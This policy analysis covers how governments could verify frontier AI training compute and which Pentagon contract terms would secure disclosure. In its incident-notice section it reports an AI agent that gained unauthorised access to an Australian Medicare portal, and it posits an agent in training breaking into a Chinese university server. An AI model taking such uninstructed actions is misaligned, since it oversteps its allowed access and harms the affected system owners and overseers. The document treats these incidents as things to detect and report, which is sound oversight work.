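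Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply and operate the chips in the trusted cluster, while the developer's side controls the outer room and everything that leaves it. The inspector could then rely on the result, and the developer could stop anyone from removing the weights. A home government might accept a simpler arrangement in which its own experts watch the developer repeat a few segments on the developer's usual machines.

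### Power metering

In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results. They draw more power while they calculate, so the load on the electricity supply rises and falls regularly. Answering customers' requests produces a less regular pattern.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes 930 five-second recordings of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip. Software trained on such recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data.

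Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different approach, also on one H200. The software learned from a recording what the declared work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the monitor could miss hidden training if the recording was incomplete or contaminated. Kimpson therefore argues that inspectors should supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training workloads. The experiment used a model with only 168 million parameters, far smaller than a frontier model, and did not test whether one sensor could monitor several chips.

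A meter for a whole building would be easier to install than one for every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea on simulated power readings in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. With at least two readings a second and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, they detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. The best disguise they tried concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows, but a full day of monitoring still exposed at least 87 per cent of disguised runs. In small training experiments, the disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

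These figures are encouraging for detecting a run, but a real data centre may not behave like the simulation. The meter detects a regular cycle, which some other kinds of computing also produce, and it gives only a rough idea of the run's size. At about one kilowatt per chip, the hypothetical cluster would use 216 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. A bill for that amount would confirm that a cluster of roughly this size had been busy, but it could have been serving customers' requests instead of training. Baker and colleagues conclude that external sensors best suit agreements in which a fairly small amount of unexplained compute does not matter.

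### Inspection and the readiness ratings

Inspectors can also visit the data centre to count the chips, compare serial numbers with the developer's list, trace the cables and check that nobody has tampered with the meters. If they visit during construction, they can look for hidden rooms, and sealed cameras can monitor the site after they leave. Officials from the host country could accompany the inspectors to protect its secrets, as they do in nuclear arms control.

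In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Seven included on-site inspectors, but only three included re-running declared work. The popularity of inspection makes sense because it needs no new technology, but inspectors who count chips do not learn what those chips computed earlier.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings are one author's judgement of the published literature. The 2025 review by Baker and colleagues does not use the same scale, but it describes what each method still lacks:

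| Method | Baker and colleagues | Ansari | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial re-running | Plausible, but needs trusted clusters and better tests for faked results | Requires research and development | Existing schemes are not provably secure or practical at frontier scale |
| Power metering | Needs suitable sensors and better predictions of normal power use | Deployable now for coarse detection, and in the near term for identifying AI work | Data centres already meter electricity, but other heavy computing can look similar |
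| Inspection of premises | Useful as a supplement to other methods | Deployable now | Needs no technical breakthrough, but takes many people and is not continuous |

The reviews disagree less about inspection than the table might suggest, because they address different questions. Ansari asks whether governments could start inspecting now, while Baker and colleagues ask whether inspection could be enough on its own. Ansari also cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, with short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample hardware, are not yet feasible.

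The rating for power monitoring may already need an update. In April 2026 Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. The two autumn papers, one by Kimpson and one by Kimpson and colleagues, now provide some. These results strengthen the case for trials at a real data centre, but they come from one chip and a simulation, which is not enough evidence to call the method ready.

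### Evidence for a home government and evidence for a rival

A developer could hand over a good deal of evidence without waiting for any of this research. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each kind would persuade the two governments.

| Evidence | Available now? | Home government | Distrustful rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job logs: which chips ran which task, and when | Yes | Probably, if they match the cloud host's invoices | No, the developer or host could alter them |
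| Chip inventory | Yes | Yes, after a site visit | Only for sites its own inspectors can visit |
| Power bills | Yes | Useful as a cross-check | Weak evidence, even if genuine |
| Staff interviews | Yes | Fairly persuasive, especially if lying is a crime | Only if people it trusts ask the questions |
| Re-run training segments | Needs a trusted cluster for a rival | Yes, perhaps on the developer's own machines | Potentially, once tests can catch faked results |
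| External power sensors | Needs new equipment | Probably more than it needs | Potentially, for signs of undeclared training |
| Traffic fingerprints | Needs a new device | Probably more than it needs | Potentially, for data that leaves the cluster |

The home government has an advantage because it can compare records from different companies and punish a false statement. If the hypothetical developer rented its 100,000 chips, the job logs for the 90-day run and the cloud host's invoices should both show 216 million chip-hours, and the power company's bill should be broadly consistent with that figure. A developer that reported half the true figure would need the host to falsify its accounts too. This check is weaker when the developer owns the data centre, because fewer of the records come from other companies.

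President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report very large training runs and cloud companies to report large clusters, until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as evidence that such reporting is workable, but notes that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies tried to mislead the government. A rival state would also worry that the developer's own government might help the developer mislead it.

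Data from the chips themselves has the same problem. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that AI chips already produce, such as power draw, so an operator could supply them without installing anything. Kimpson reports that this method identified training with 98 per cent accuracy across nine types of chip, but accuracy fell as low as 43 per cent against one way of disguising the training. A home government could reasonably ask for these readings now. A rival would object that the operator controls the chips and could send false or old data, so researchers want to clamp a separate sensor to the power supply.

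Unlike hardware, interviews could be used almost immediately. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and getting that many people to tell the same false story would be difficult. A small, carefully chosen team would be easier to keep quiet, and AI may reduce the number of people a project needs.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) collects precedents for involving people in this way. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff, and American regulators have stationed full-time inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. Scher also suggests that several employees from different divisions sign each declaration. The paper is about enforcing a halt to some AI research, but the same methods could support a declaration about training compute. A home government could station its own staff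 at a developer fairly easily, but it would be much more reluctant to admit a rival's officials, who might use private interviews to recruit spies.

A rival could still learn something from records it does not fully trust. If Washington gave Beijing a list of large American data centres and the number of chips in each, Chinese analysts could check it against satellite images, company announcements and their own intelligence. One false entry could discredit the whole list, so Washington would have some reason to be accurate.

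Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 chips, but may miss smaller ones. They also cite an Epoch AI count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but matched only 15 per cent of the total to particular facilities. A rival could therefore learn a lot from an official list about where the chips are. It would need the job logs, or better evidence, to find out how many were training a new model.

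## Contract terms that would supply the missing information

A developer's home government could check a compute figure against job logs, chip inventories and invoices if it could get them. The Pentagon contracts that Biddle described entitle officials to briefings and forecasts, but none of the quoted wording covers those records. Seven more contract terms could supply much of the missing information. The sample wording for each does not come from a signed contract, but several terms build on ideas that governments or companies have already tried.

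| Term | What already exists | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | A federal rule proposed in 2024 | Notice before each run, as a contract duty |
| Compute account | The same proposal asked how large clusters were | An account of how the developer used them |
| Tests of the best internal model | Voluntary tests of models that developers submit | A duty to submit the best one |
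| Security assessment | Proposals from the government and a developer | A staged theft at every site |
| Incident notice | Voluntary federal guidance | A deadline and a duty to look |
| Audit rights | Pledges to let outside evaluators into developers | The same access to cloud hosts and integrators |
| Release term | A proposal to publish capability milestones | Almost everything, including the foreign recipient |

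### The rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024

The best starting point for the wording is a draft rule that the US Commerce Department published in the Federal Register (2024). It would have applied to any company that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and internal connections faster than 300 gigabits per second.

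Four times a year, a company would have had to tell the department about any such activity planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover at least:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
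- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done about them
- anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security.

The hypothetical run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations described earlier would have been well over the limit. The cluster's 100,000 chips have a combined peak of exactly 10²⁰ operations per second, so the rule would have covered the cluster only if the company had added at least one more chip.

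The department thought that no more than 15 companies exceeded either threshold. It estimated that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey, less than the working time of three people.

The rule does not appear to have taken effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as unfinished that November. Two months later President Trump revoked the order behind it, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. But the department had already sent developers a mandatory survey on the same subjects in January 2024, so at least some companies have answered questions like these.

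### Notice of training runs

> The developer will notify the government at least 30 days before starting a training run that it expects to exceed 10²⁶ operations or to produce its most capable model. The notice will give the site, the number of chips, the expected compute and the planned end date. Further training of the same model counts toward the 10²⁶ total.

With this notice, officials would know about a model months before they could use it. As evidence, the developer could provide its internal approval for the training run and its cluster reservation, which it needs anyway.

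The 30 days would close a gap in the 2024 draft rule. Under that rule, a company that decided on 20 January to start a run on 1 February would not have had to report it until 15 April, when a 90-day run would have little more than two weeks left. The draft also did not specify whether a company should add up several rounds of training on one model, so the last sentence of the sample wording does.

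The notices would be commercially sensitive. A competitor who saw them would know roughly when to expect the next model, and an investor could trade on them.

The choice of threshold is harder to defend. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to computing thresholds. A developer with better methods might train the world's strongest model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and not have to notify anyone. Thresholds also go out of date, and Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used to train Grok 4 is already five times this threshold.

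The second trigger, a run that the developer expects to produce its most capable model, should catch most of the efficient runs. Officials cannot easily check what a company expects, but a company that claimed every successful run was unexpected would soon lose their trust. The compute threshold is still worth keeping because a rival worried about a race wants to know how large the run was as well as how good the result is. The government could revise the threshold every year. The Commerce Department planned periodic revisions.

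### A compute account with records to back it up

> Every three months, the developer will account for all the computing at each of its large AI clusters, divided into training, inference, experiments, faults and idle time. It will report how many tokens each large run processed. It will keep the job logs and invoices for three years, and it will keep the saved copies of each model until the government has chosen which parts of the run to check.

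The 2024 rule would have given the government the location and total computing power of each large cluster. The government could not have determined from those facts alone whether a cluster was training a new model or answering customers' questions. An account of how the whole cluster's time was used would show both this and how much computing the developer could not explain.

The token count would help officials catch an operator that understated how fast its chips worked. An official could use the token count and the model's size to estimate the training compute independently, with the rule of thumb described earlier. If that estimate was far above the developer's figure, the official would know to ask about the chips' speed.

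This term would expose more of the company's business than any other, because it would show how the company divides its computing between research and paying customers and how large its unreleased models are. The company's home government would have to keep the full account from competitors, including those that sell to the same ministry.

Storage would not be a serious obstacle. If each saved copy of a model took up 15 terabytes, 2,160 hourly copies from a 90-day run would need about 32 petabytes. At the price Cankaya and colleagues assumed for their traffic records, the drives would cost about €580,000, a small fraction of the cost of the cluster.

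A security officer at the developer could object, with better reason, that thousands of saved copies, some of them nearly as good as the finished model, would give a thief more to steal. The developer should therefore keep the copies under the same protection as the live weights and send the government only a hash of each one as the run proceeds. Soon after the run ends, officials would choose perhaps 20 intervals at random to check, and the developer could delete the copies not needed for those checks. The hashes would let officials detect whether the developer had replaced a copy before the check.

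### Testing the best model the developer has

> Every three months, the developer will let government testers examine its most capable model, whether or not it plans to release that model. It will give the testers the tools and settings that its own staff use to get the best results. A senior officer will sign a statement that the developer has no model more capable than the one examined, apart from any listed as still in training.

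The signed statement matters most because testers cannot tell from one model whether the company has a better one. An officer of the company who signed a false statement would take a personal risk, as would any colleagues who knew it was false.

The contract needs to define "most capable", because one model may be best at mathematics and another at breaking into networks. It could list a few areas that matter for security and require the developer to submit its best model in each. Testers would compare their scores with the developer's, and a large difference would suggest that one side had not brought out the model's full abilities.

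The US government now tests powerful models with their safeguards removed. Developers would worry about letting outsiders handle such models, since a leak could do real damage, but they already accept that risk in these tests.

### Whether the testing agreements are already enough

In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on "state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased". Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and staff from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, including in classified settings. OpenAI and Anthropic also have agreements, according to Tom's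 Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

A developer could reasonably ask why the Pentagon also needs a capability term, since officials can already test advanced models before their public release, often under better conditions than a military user would have. A second testing programme at the Pentagon would waste the time of a small number of experts.

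But the agreements are voluntary, and nothing in the announcement obliges a developer to submit its best model or to say whether it has a better one. Testing under the June 2026 executive order depends on a planned release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered". Participating developers are then asked to provide those models for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners. If a company keeps a model for its own research, that testing period may never begin.

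The order's tests are also narrow. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework the White House completed in August covers hacking. A rival would also want to know whether a model could speed up AI research. The government had not published the framework when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

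The centre may not be able to do this work either. Since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), it has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A home government might not mind that arrangement, but it would give a rival another reason to doubt the results.

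The objection therefore holds for the testing but not for the choice of model. The contract could let a developer meet its duty by sending CAISI its best model with the signed statement, as long as the Pentagon received the results.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes going further than the present system, with mandatory testing of the most capable models before public release and regular independent assessments that would examine "highly capable internal deployments". It also proposes that agencies stop buying products for sensitive work if those products rely on untested frontier models. A policy paper doesn't commit the company to anything, but OpenAI would find it awkward to call the term unreasonable in principle.

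### Security of training clusters and stored weights

> Once a year, an assessor chosen by the government will examine every site where the developer trains frontier models or stores their weights, including rented sites. The developer will list every copy of the weights and everyone who can open it. The assessor will try to remove a dummy set of weights from each site without being noticed.

The Pentagon examines the copy of a model on its own network, but a thief can target a copy held elsewhere. A contract term could extend the examination to every copy. Officials would learn much more from a list of the copies, the access records and the result of a staged theft than from a description of the company's security policy.

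The 2024 rule would have required companies to describe how they protect training and weights. According to the Federal Register notice, the reason was military: the government could not easily rely on a model that hostile actors might disable or manipulate. OpenAI has proposed that companies protect unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal staff, and that outside assessors check model security. Neither the rule nor the proposal contains a direct precedent for the staged theft, although companies commonly hire people to try to break into their systems.

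The assessor's full report would be very useful to a thief, so the developer could keep it on its own premises. Cleared officials would read it there and take away only an overall grade and a list of repair deadlines. A foreign intelligence service could still try to recruit the assessor, but that risk is probably worth taking because the developer can't fix weaknesses it doesn't know about.

Washington could share very little of this information with a rival. If it released only favorable assessment results, Beijing would soon learn to infer a bad result whenever none was released. Releasing only the date of each assessment would be safer.

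### Incident notice and the Medicare case

> The developer will notify the government within 24 hours of finding signs that a model has entered a computer system without permission or evaded its controls, or that someone has copied its weights. This covers models in training and testing as well as released ones. The developer will check its agents' outside connections weekly for such signs. It will keep the logs and warn the owner of any affected system.

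The Australian Medicare case is a useful test of this wording. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about the access in August and notified the government on 10 September.

A 24-hour deadline would have shortened the second delay by 39 days if OpenAI learned of the access on 1 August, or by nine days if it learned on 31 August. But it would not have shortened the time between the access and its discovery, which was at least a month and perhaps three. The weekly check is meant to shorten that period. It would work only if the company's monitoring could recognise the access as improper, and an agent that uses a website in an ordinary way may not stand out.

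The case also shows why a duty to notify the Pentagon is not enough. The portal was in Australia, so Australian officials needed the warning most. If the contract had required notice only to the US government, they would have had to wait for Washington to pass the warning on. The duty to warn the system's owner avoids this delay.

Federal agencies have already defined this kind of event. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published voluntary practices for an "SI control incident". According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, this is an incident in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's limits. The agencies ask companies to preserve the model weights and the test environment for investigators, and to share details of incidents and near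 misses with the government.

A contract could borrow most of that wording, but probably not the word "significant", because a company could spend weeks deciding whether looking at a health portal was significant. OpenAI's proposal to require reports of critical incidents involving deployed models is too narrow, because it could leave out events like the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a safety exercise.

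Early reports will sometimes be wrong, and a hasty message that an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese power company might cause the panic it was meant to prevent. The first notice should therefore state only which system the agent entered, when it did so, and whether anyone had instructed it to. A fuller account should follow a week later. Chinese engineers might find the intrusion in their own logs anyway, and they would be more alarmed if Washington had said nothing.

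### Audit rights over cloud hosts and integrators

> The developer will require every company that hosts its training or inference, or builds its models into a government system, to keep records of that work for three years and show them to the government's auditor. Those companies will require the same of their own suppliers. No company will punish an employee for answering the auditor truthfully.

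The cloud host's invoices could corroborate the developer's job logs, and an integrator such as Palantir could supply records of how the military used the model. Without a contract term covering those companies' records, the developer could disclose only its own.

The recent pledges on outside evaluators cover only developers. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. At the end of the month, a voluntary White House accord encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". But CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) found that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to.

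An evaluator based at the developer could check the compute account better than almost anyone, by reading the job logs and asking engineers about them. It is less certain that the engineers would answer. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. With the last sentence of the sample wording in the contract, employees would know in advance that they could answer an auditor's questions, though it would not settle a dispute like that one.

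Under this term, the government would also choose the auditor. This would address a complaint in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that claims about AI safety still rest on tests by AI companies or by assessors they selected.

A cloud company would reasonably object that an auditor might see other customers' business, because one data centre can serve hundreds of firms. To limit this, the auditor could work from totals for the developer's account and look at individual machines only when the totals did not add up. Some exposure would remain, since subtracting the developer's share from the host's total capacity gives a rough idea of the other customers' combined share.

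The Defense Production Act, on which the 2024 rule relied, already gives the president broad power to inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property" and take sworn testimony for the purposes of the act. A contract would give officials routine access to records such as invoices, so they would not have to invoke a law that sounds like an emergency measure.

The Pentagon's buyers might not think to ask for a supplier's training records. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the Pentagon's August 2025 guide to intellectual property in AI programmes, which aims to secure the rights needed to use, maintain, repair and upgrade a system. Those aims are sensible, but they don't naturally lead buyers to ask for training records. The paper also cites a 2006 finding by government auditors that the Army and the Air Force had trouble planning the upkeep of some weapon systems,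 including the F-22 fighter, because they had not acquired the rights to the technical data. Buyers can ask for such rights more easily before they sign a contract.

### A term that allows release to a rival

> The developer and the government will write a separate, unclassified summary of each report. The summary may state a run's compute to within a factor of two, the quarter the run will end, broad test results, the date of the latest security assessment, and hashes of the supporting records. After allowing the developer 14 days to object to particular facts, the government may give the summary to a listed foreign government that provides the same kinds of facts in return. The government may pass on incident notices at once.

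The other six terms give the home government information. Without this one, the developer could treat everything it had handed over as a trade secret, and officials might have no right to share it.

The 2024 rule would have brought the information only as far as the US government. The Federal Register notice promised companies confidentiality under the Defense Production Act, which forbids disclosure unless the president decides that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence. That protection probably made companies more willing to answer, but it is a poor basis for regularly sharing information with Beijing.

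A term like this has no close precedent. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) comes nearest. It suggested telling the public when a developer first reaches a major new capability, but not how. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company. This would also suit a rival state, which cares more about whether an American developer has reached the milestone than about which one did. OpenAI also mentions confidence-building measures between governments, but it means a network of safety institutes, and it calls for tighter chip export controls in the same document.

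Releasing the summary could make a race worse. If Beijing learned that an American run was three times as large as anything in China, it might respond by building faster, and rounding the figure would not hide a gap of that size. But a government without a figure may assume something worse, and Chinese analysts can already estimate much from satellite images and company announcements. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger, so the term permits release without requiring it. Washington could withhold a summary that seemed likely to alarm Beijing, though it could expect Beijing to do the same.

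Classification can block this step even when everyone involved wants the exchange. The June executive order calls for a "classified benchmarking process", as IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* notes. If officials put a compute figure in the same document as the benchmark results, they may need a declassification decision before they can share either. They should keep the releasable facts in a separate document from the start.

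### One training run under all seven terms

Suppose a developer plans a 90-day training run on its 100,000 chips, starting on 1 March 2027. On 12 April, an AI agent in training breaks into a server at a Chinese university. The table shows how the run unfolds, with the government using its audit rights in the third column and the release term in the fourth.

| Stage | Developer reports | Home government can check | Rival receives | Rival still cannot confirm |
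|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, 30 January | The site, the chips, about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and an end date of 29 May | The cluster reservation, and the site itself | A run above 10²⁶ operations will end in the second quarter | Whether a larger run is planned elsewhere |
| Incident, 13 April | The server, the time and the lack of any instruction | The agent's logs and the saved model | The same facts, within a day or so | That nobody gave the order |
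| Tests, June | The model, its tools and the signed statement | The scores, by running the tests | Broad results | Whether a stronger model exists |
| Compute account, July | How the cluster spent its time | Invoices, power bills and re-run segments | 2 to 4 × 10²⁶ operations, with hashes | The figure |
| Security assessment, autumn | Every site and every copy of the weights | The assessor's report | The date | How well the sites did |

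The July account might divide the cluster's 216 million chip-hours like this:

| Use | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The declared run | 194.4 million | 90% |
| Smaller experiments | 10.8 million | 5% |
| Faults and idle time | 8.6 million | 4% |
| Unexplained | 2.2 million | 1% |

The declared run comes to 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations at 40 per cent of peak speed. The developer also reports that the model has 1 trillion active parameters and was trained on 47 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that training would take about the same amount of compute, so the two figures are consistent. The unexplained hours could have supplied about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. An official who also had matching invoices from the cloud host could reasonably accept the account.

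Officials in Beijing would have much less information. They could use satellites to look for the data centre, which would be large enough to detect, so they would probably find out if Washington had made it up. They could also compare the broad test results with the finished model once the developer released it.

The incident notice might be the most useful thing Chinese officials received. The university could check the time and the server against its own logs, and the officials would know that Washington had reported the break-in promptly. They would still have to decide whether to believe the break-in was an accident.

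The hashes would have no immediate use, because Chinese officials could not see the records behind them. But if the two countries later agreed to inspections, an inspector could use the hashes to confirm that the developer had not rewritten its records since 2027. Sharing the hashes would take almost no effort and reveal nothing about the model.

Beijing could not rule out a second training run elsewhere. The developer might have rented chips abroad and left them out of its account, and the home government might have missed this or helped to hide it. Another American company might be training a larger model without a defence contract. The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products, so terms that applied only to the Pentagon's current suppliers could leave out Anthropic's next model.

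## Whether the Pentagon could obtain and enforce such terms

The law on other transaction agreements would let the Pentagon write all seven terms into a contract if the developer agreed to them. Getting a developer to agree would be harder, because the Pentagon's known payments are very small compared with a large developer's revenue, and the department has used its bargaining power mainly to win freedom in how it uses the models. A developer without a contract would also have no duty to report anything.

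### What an other transaction agreement leaves open

Most American government contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which has standard clauses on matters such as audits, changes and disputes. Other transaction agreements fall outside the FAR, so the two sides start with a "blank sheet of paper", according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The Pentagon committed more than $18 billion through these agreements in fiscal year 2024, up from $1.8 billion in 2016, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered it to prefer them.

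A negotiator can ask for almost any disclosure, because the Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) tells officials to assume that a practice is allowed if it serves the government's interest and no law, regulation or executive order forbids it. But the guide's other advice would deter a cautious official from seeking several of the proposed terms. It recommends generally leaving audit provisions out of fixed-amount agreements, such as OpenAI's, and expects these agreements to need little performance reporting. It also strongly discourages requirements that would make a company change its accounting system.

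This is good advice for buying a prototype at a fixed price, but an official who wanted a compute account would have to explain to colleagues why this purchase was different.

A reporting duty would also be hard to add later. The government can order some changes to a standard contract without the contractor's consent, but it can do so under an other transaction agreement only if the agreement gives it that right. Unless a redacted passage gives it that right, the Pentagon would need OpenAI's consent to add a compute account to the existing agreement. The two sides have already amended the agreement several times, so consent is possible.

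The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* normally requires an agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments to let the head of GAO examine the records of any party and of anyone who helps carry out the work. The requirement has exceptions for companies that have not recently accepted government audits, and a senior contracting official can waive it after telling Congress why.

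It is unclear whether OpenAI's agreement passes the $5 million threshold. The Pentagon announced it at $200 million, but HigherGov lists a potential value of $1,999,999. Even if the clause applies, OpenAI could argue that records of its general training have nothing to do with a military prototype. GAO might use the clause for an occasional investigation, but that would be a poor substitute for quarterly reports to the Pentagon.

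### Follow-on production awards

A successful prototype can lead to a much larger purchase. If the Pentagon chose the company competitively and the company completes the prototype, the department can award it production work without another competition. The award can be a second other transaction agreement or a standard contract under the FAR. HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as competed, so OpenAI probably meets the competition requirement.

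For a follow-on award above $100 million, a senior official must state in writing that using this authority is "essential to meet critical national security objectives" and notify the defence committees in Congress. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who can do this.

The best time to ask for training information is probably before a follow-on award. OpenAI's agreement runs until June 2027, and by then officials will know which of the company's briefings were useful and which were vague. The company will also want the production work. The Department of Defense recommends setting the criteria for success and the price of any production award early, and officials could list the reports they expect at the same time.

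The Pentagon would also have to choose the type of contract. GAO examined 18 weapon systems that the Pentagon had begun developing under other transaction agreements, and found that ten planned to switch to standard contracts for production. Officials told GAO that standard contracts gave them a better view of the contractor's costs.

A standard commercial contract for AI might help less. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 raised the thresholds for cost accounting standards and for the rules on cost and pricing data, according to Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026). A separate purchasing route lets the Pentagon invite commercial proposals and later buy more from a winner without further competition. Congress extended this authority from "innovative" commercial products to all commercial products, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, a law firm's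 summary. Nextgov adds that the resulting awards can themselves be other transaction agreements. The Pentagon thus has several quick ways to buy more AI, none of which would require it to ask about training.

### Would a reporting duty be enforceable?

In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, doubts that contracts can substitute for public law. She focuses mainly on limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which she argues the United States increasingly sets in agreements with individual companies. These agreements bind only the parties that sign them. If the military crosses a limit, the company can usually seek a remedy only after the surveillance or the strike has happened.

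The usual remedy comes from the Contract Disputes Act, under which a contractor normally keeps working while it pursues a claim and receives money if it wins. The act does not apply to other transactions, because it covers procurement contracts and Congress created other transactions as a separate category. For those, the Pentagon and the developer have to write their own procedure for resolving disputes, or they may also end up disputing which procedure to follow.

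Tillipman was writing about promises that restrict the government. A reporting duty restricts the developer, which makes it easier to enforce in some ways. The military could use a model for a forbidden purpose on a classified network without anyone outside noticing, but an official expecting a quarterly compute account would know the day it failed to arrive. The official could then withhold money, since the Department of Defense recommends listing important reports separately in the payment schedule and holding back a suitable amount if one is missing. Enforcement after the deadline would also still be worthwhile because a late account is useful, while a strike that broke a promise could not be undone.

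However, only some of the proposed duties have a due date:

| Promise | How the other side might discover a breach | What would a late report be worth? |
|---|---|---|
| The military will not use the model for a forbidden purpose | The developer's filters, a leak or the news | Very little, because the use has already happened |
| The developer will send a compute account every quarter | Nothing arrives on the due date | Most of its original value |
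| The developer will submit its best model every quarter | No model arrives, or a better one appears later | A good deal, if the model is still the best |
| The developer will give notice of a large training run | The next compute account, or the finished model | Little, once the run is over |
| The developer will report an intrusion by its model | The victim, or the developer's logs | Little in a crisis |

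If a developer started a large run without telling the Pentagon, officials would not know to expect a notice. They might discover the run only when the developer had to explain its chip use in the next compute account. A false account would be even harder to detect, because it would arrive on time and look like an honest one. The audit rights would therefore matter more than any penalty for lateness.

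Tillipman's point about signatories is harder to answer. The Department of Defense advises officials to decide which terms a company should pass on to its subcontractors. But a cloud company that rents training machines to a developer may have no part in the military prototype. The developer would then have to renegotiate its commercial lease to give the government's auditor access, and the cloud company could refuse.

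A rival state would not be a signatory either. If the Pentagon overlooked a missing report to keep a supplier happy, Beijing would have no claim against anyone and might never find out. The Pentagon and the supplier could also remove a duty from the contract without telling the public, and as quickly as OpenAI and the Pentagon changed their surveillance terms, whereas Congress would have to repeal a law in public.

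### How much the money matters

The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue had passed an annual rate of $40 billion. If the Pentagon paid the full $200 million over the two years of its agreement, that would be $100 million a year, or about 0.25 per cent of OpenAI's revenue.

The Pentagon first committed far less, $1,999,998 according to HigherGov. At its August rate, OpenAI would bring in that much revenue in about 26 minutes. The Pentagon may also be paying for classified work that this record does not capture, so the total could be higher.

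These sums limit what officials could achieve by withholding payment. If they tied a tenth of the full $200 million to eight quarterly accounts of compute use, each account would be worth $2.5 million, or about half an hour of the company's revenue. If they could withhold only a tenth of the $2 million, each would be worth $25,000. A company that regarded its compute figures as a valuable secret would give up either amount rather than disclose them.

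The Pentagon can offer more than the first payment. A follow-on award could be much larger, and a company that works on classified networks learns about a customer that few of its competitors can reach. The department can also play suppliers off against each other. Tillipman recounts that OpenAI's Sam Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would in effect tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want".

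Competition among AI companies helps the Pentagon less with disclosure than with usage rights. If one company won't let the military use its model for a certain task, another company's model may do the job. But officials can't learn how OpenAI trained its models from xAI's records. If the Pentagon dropped a supplier for refusing to report its training, officials would lose whatever else that supplier had been telling them.

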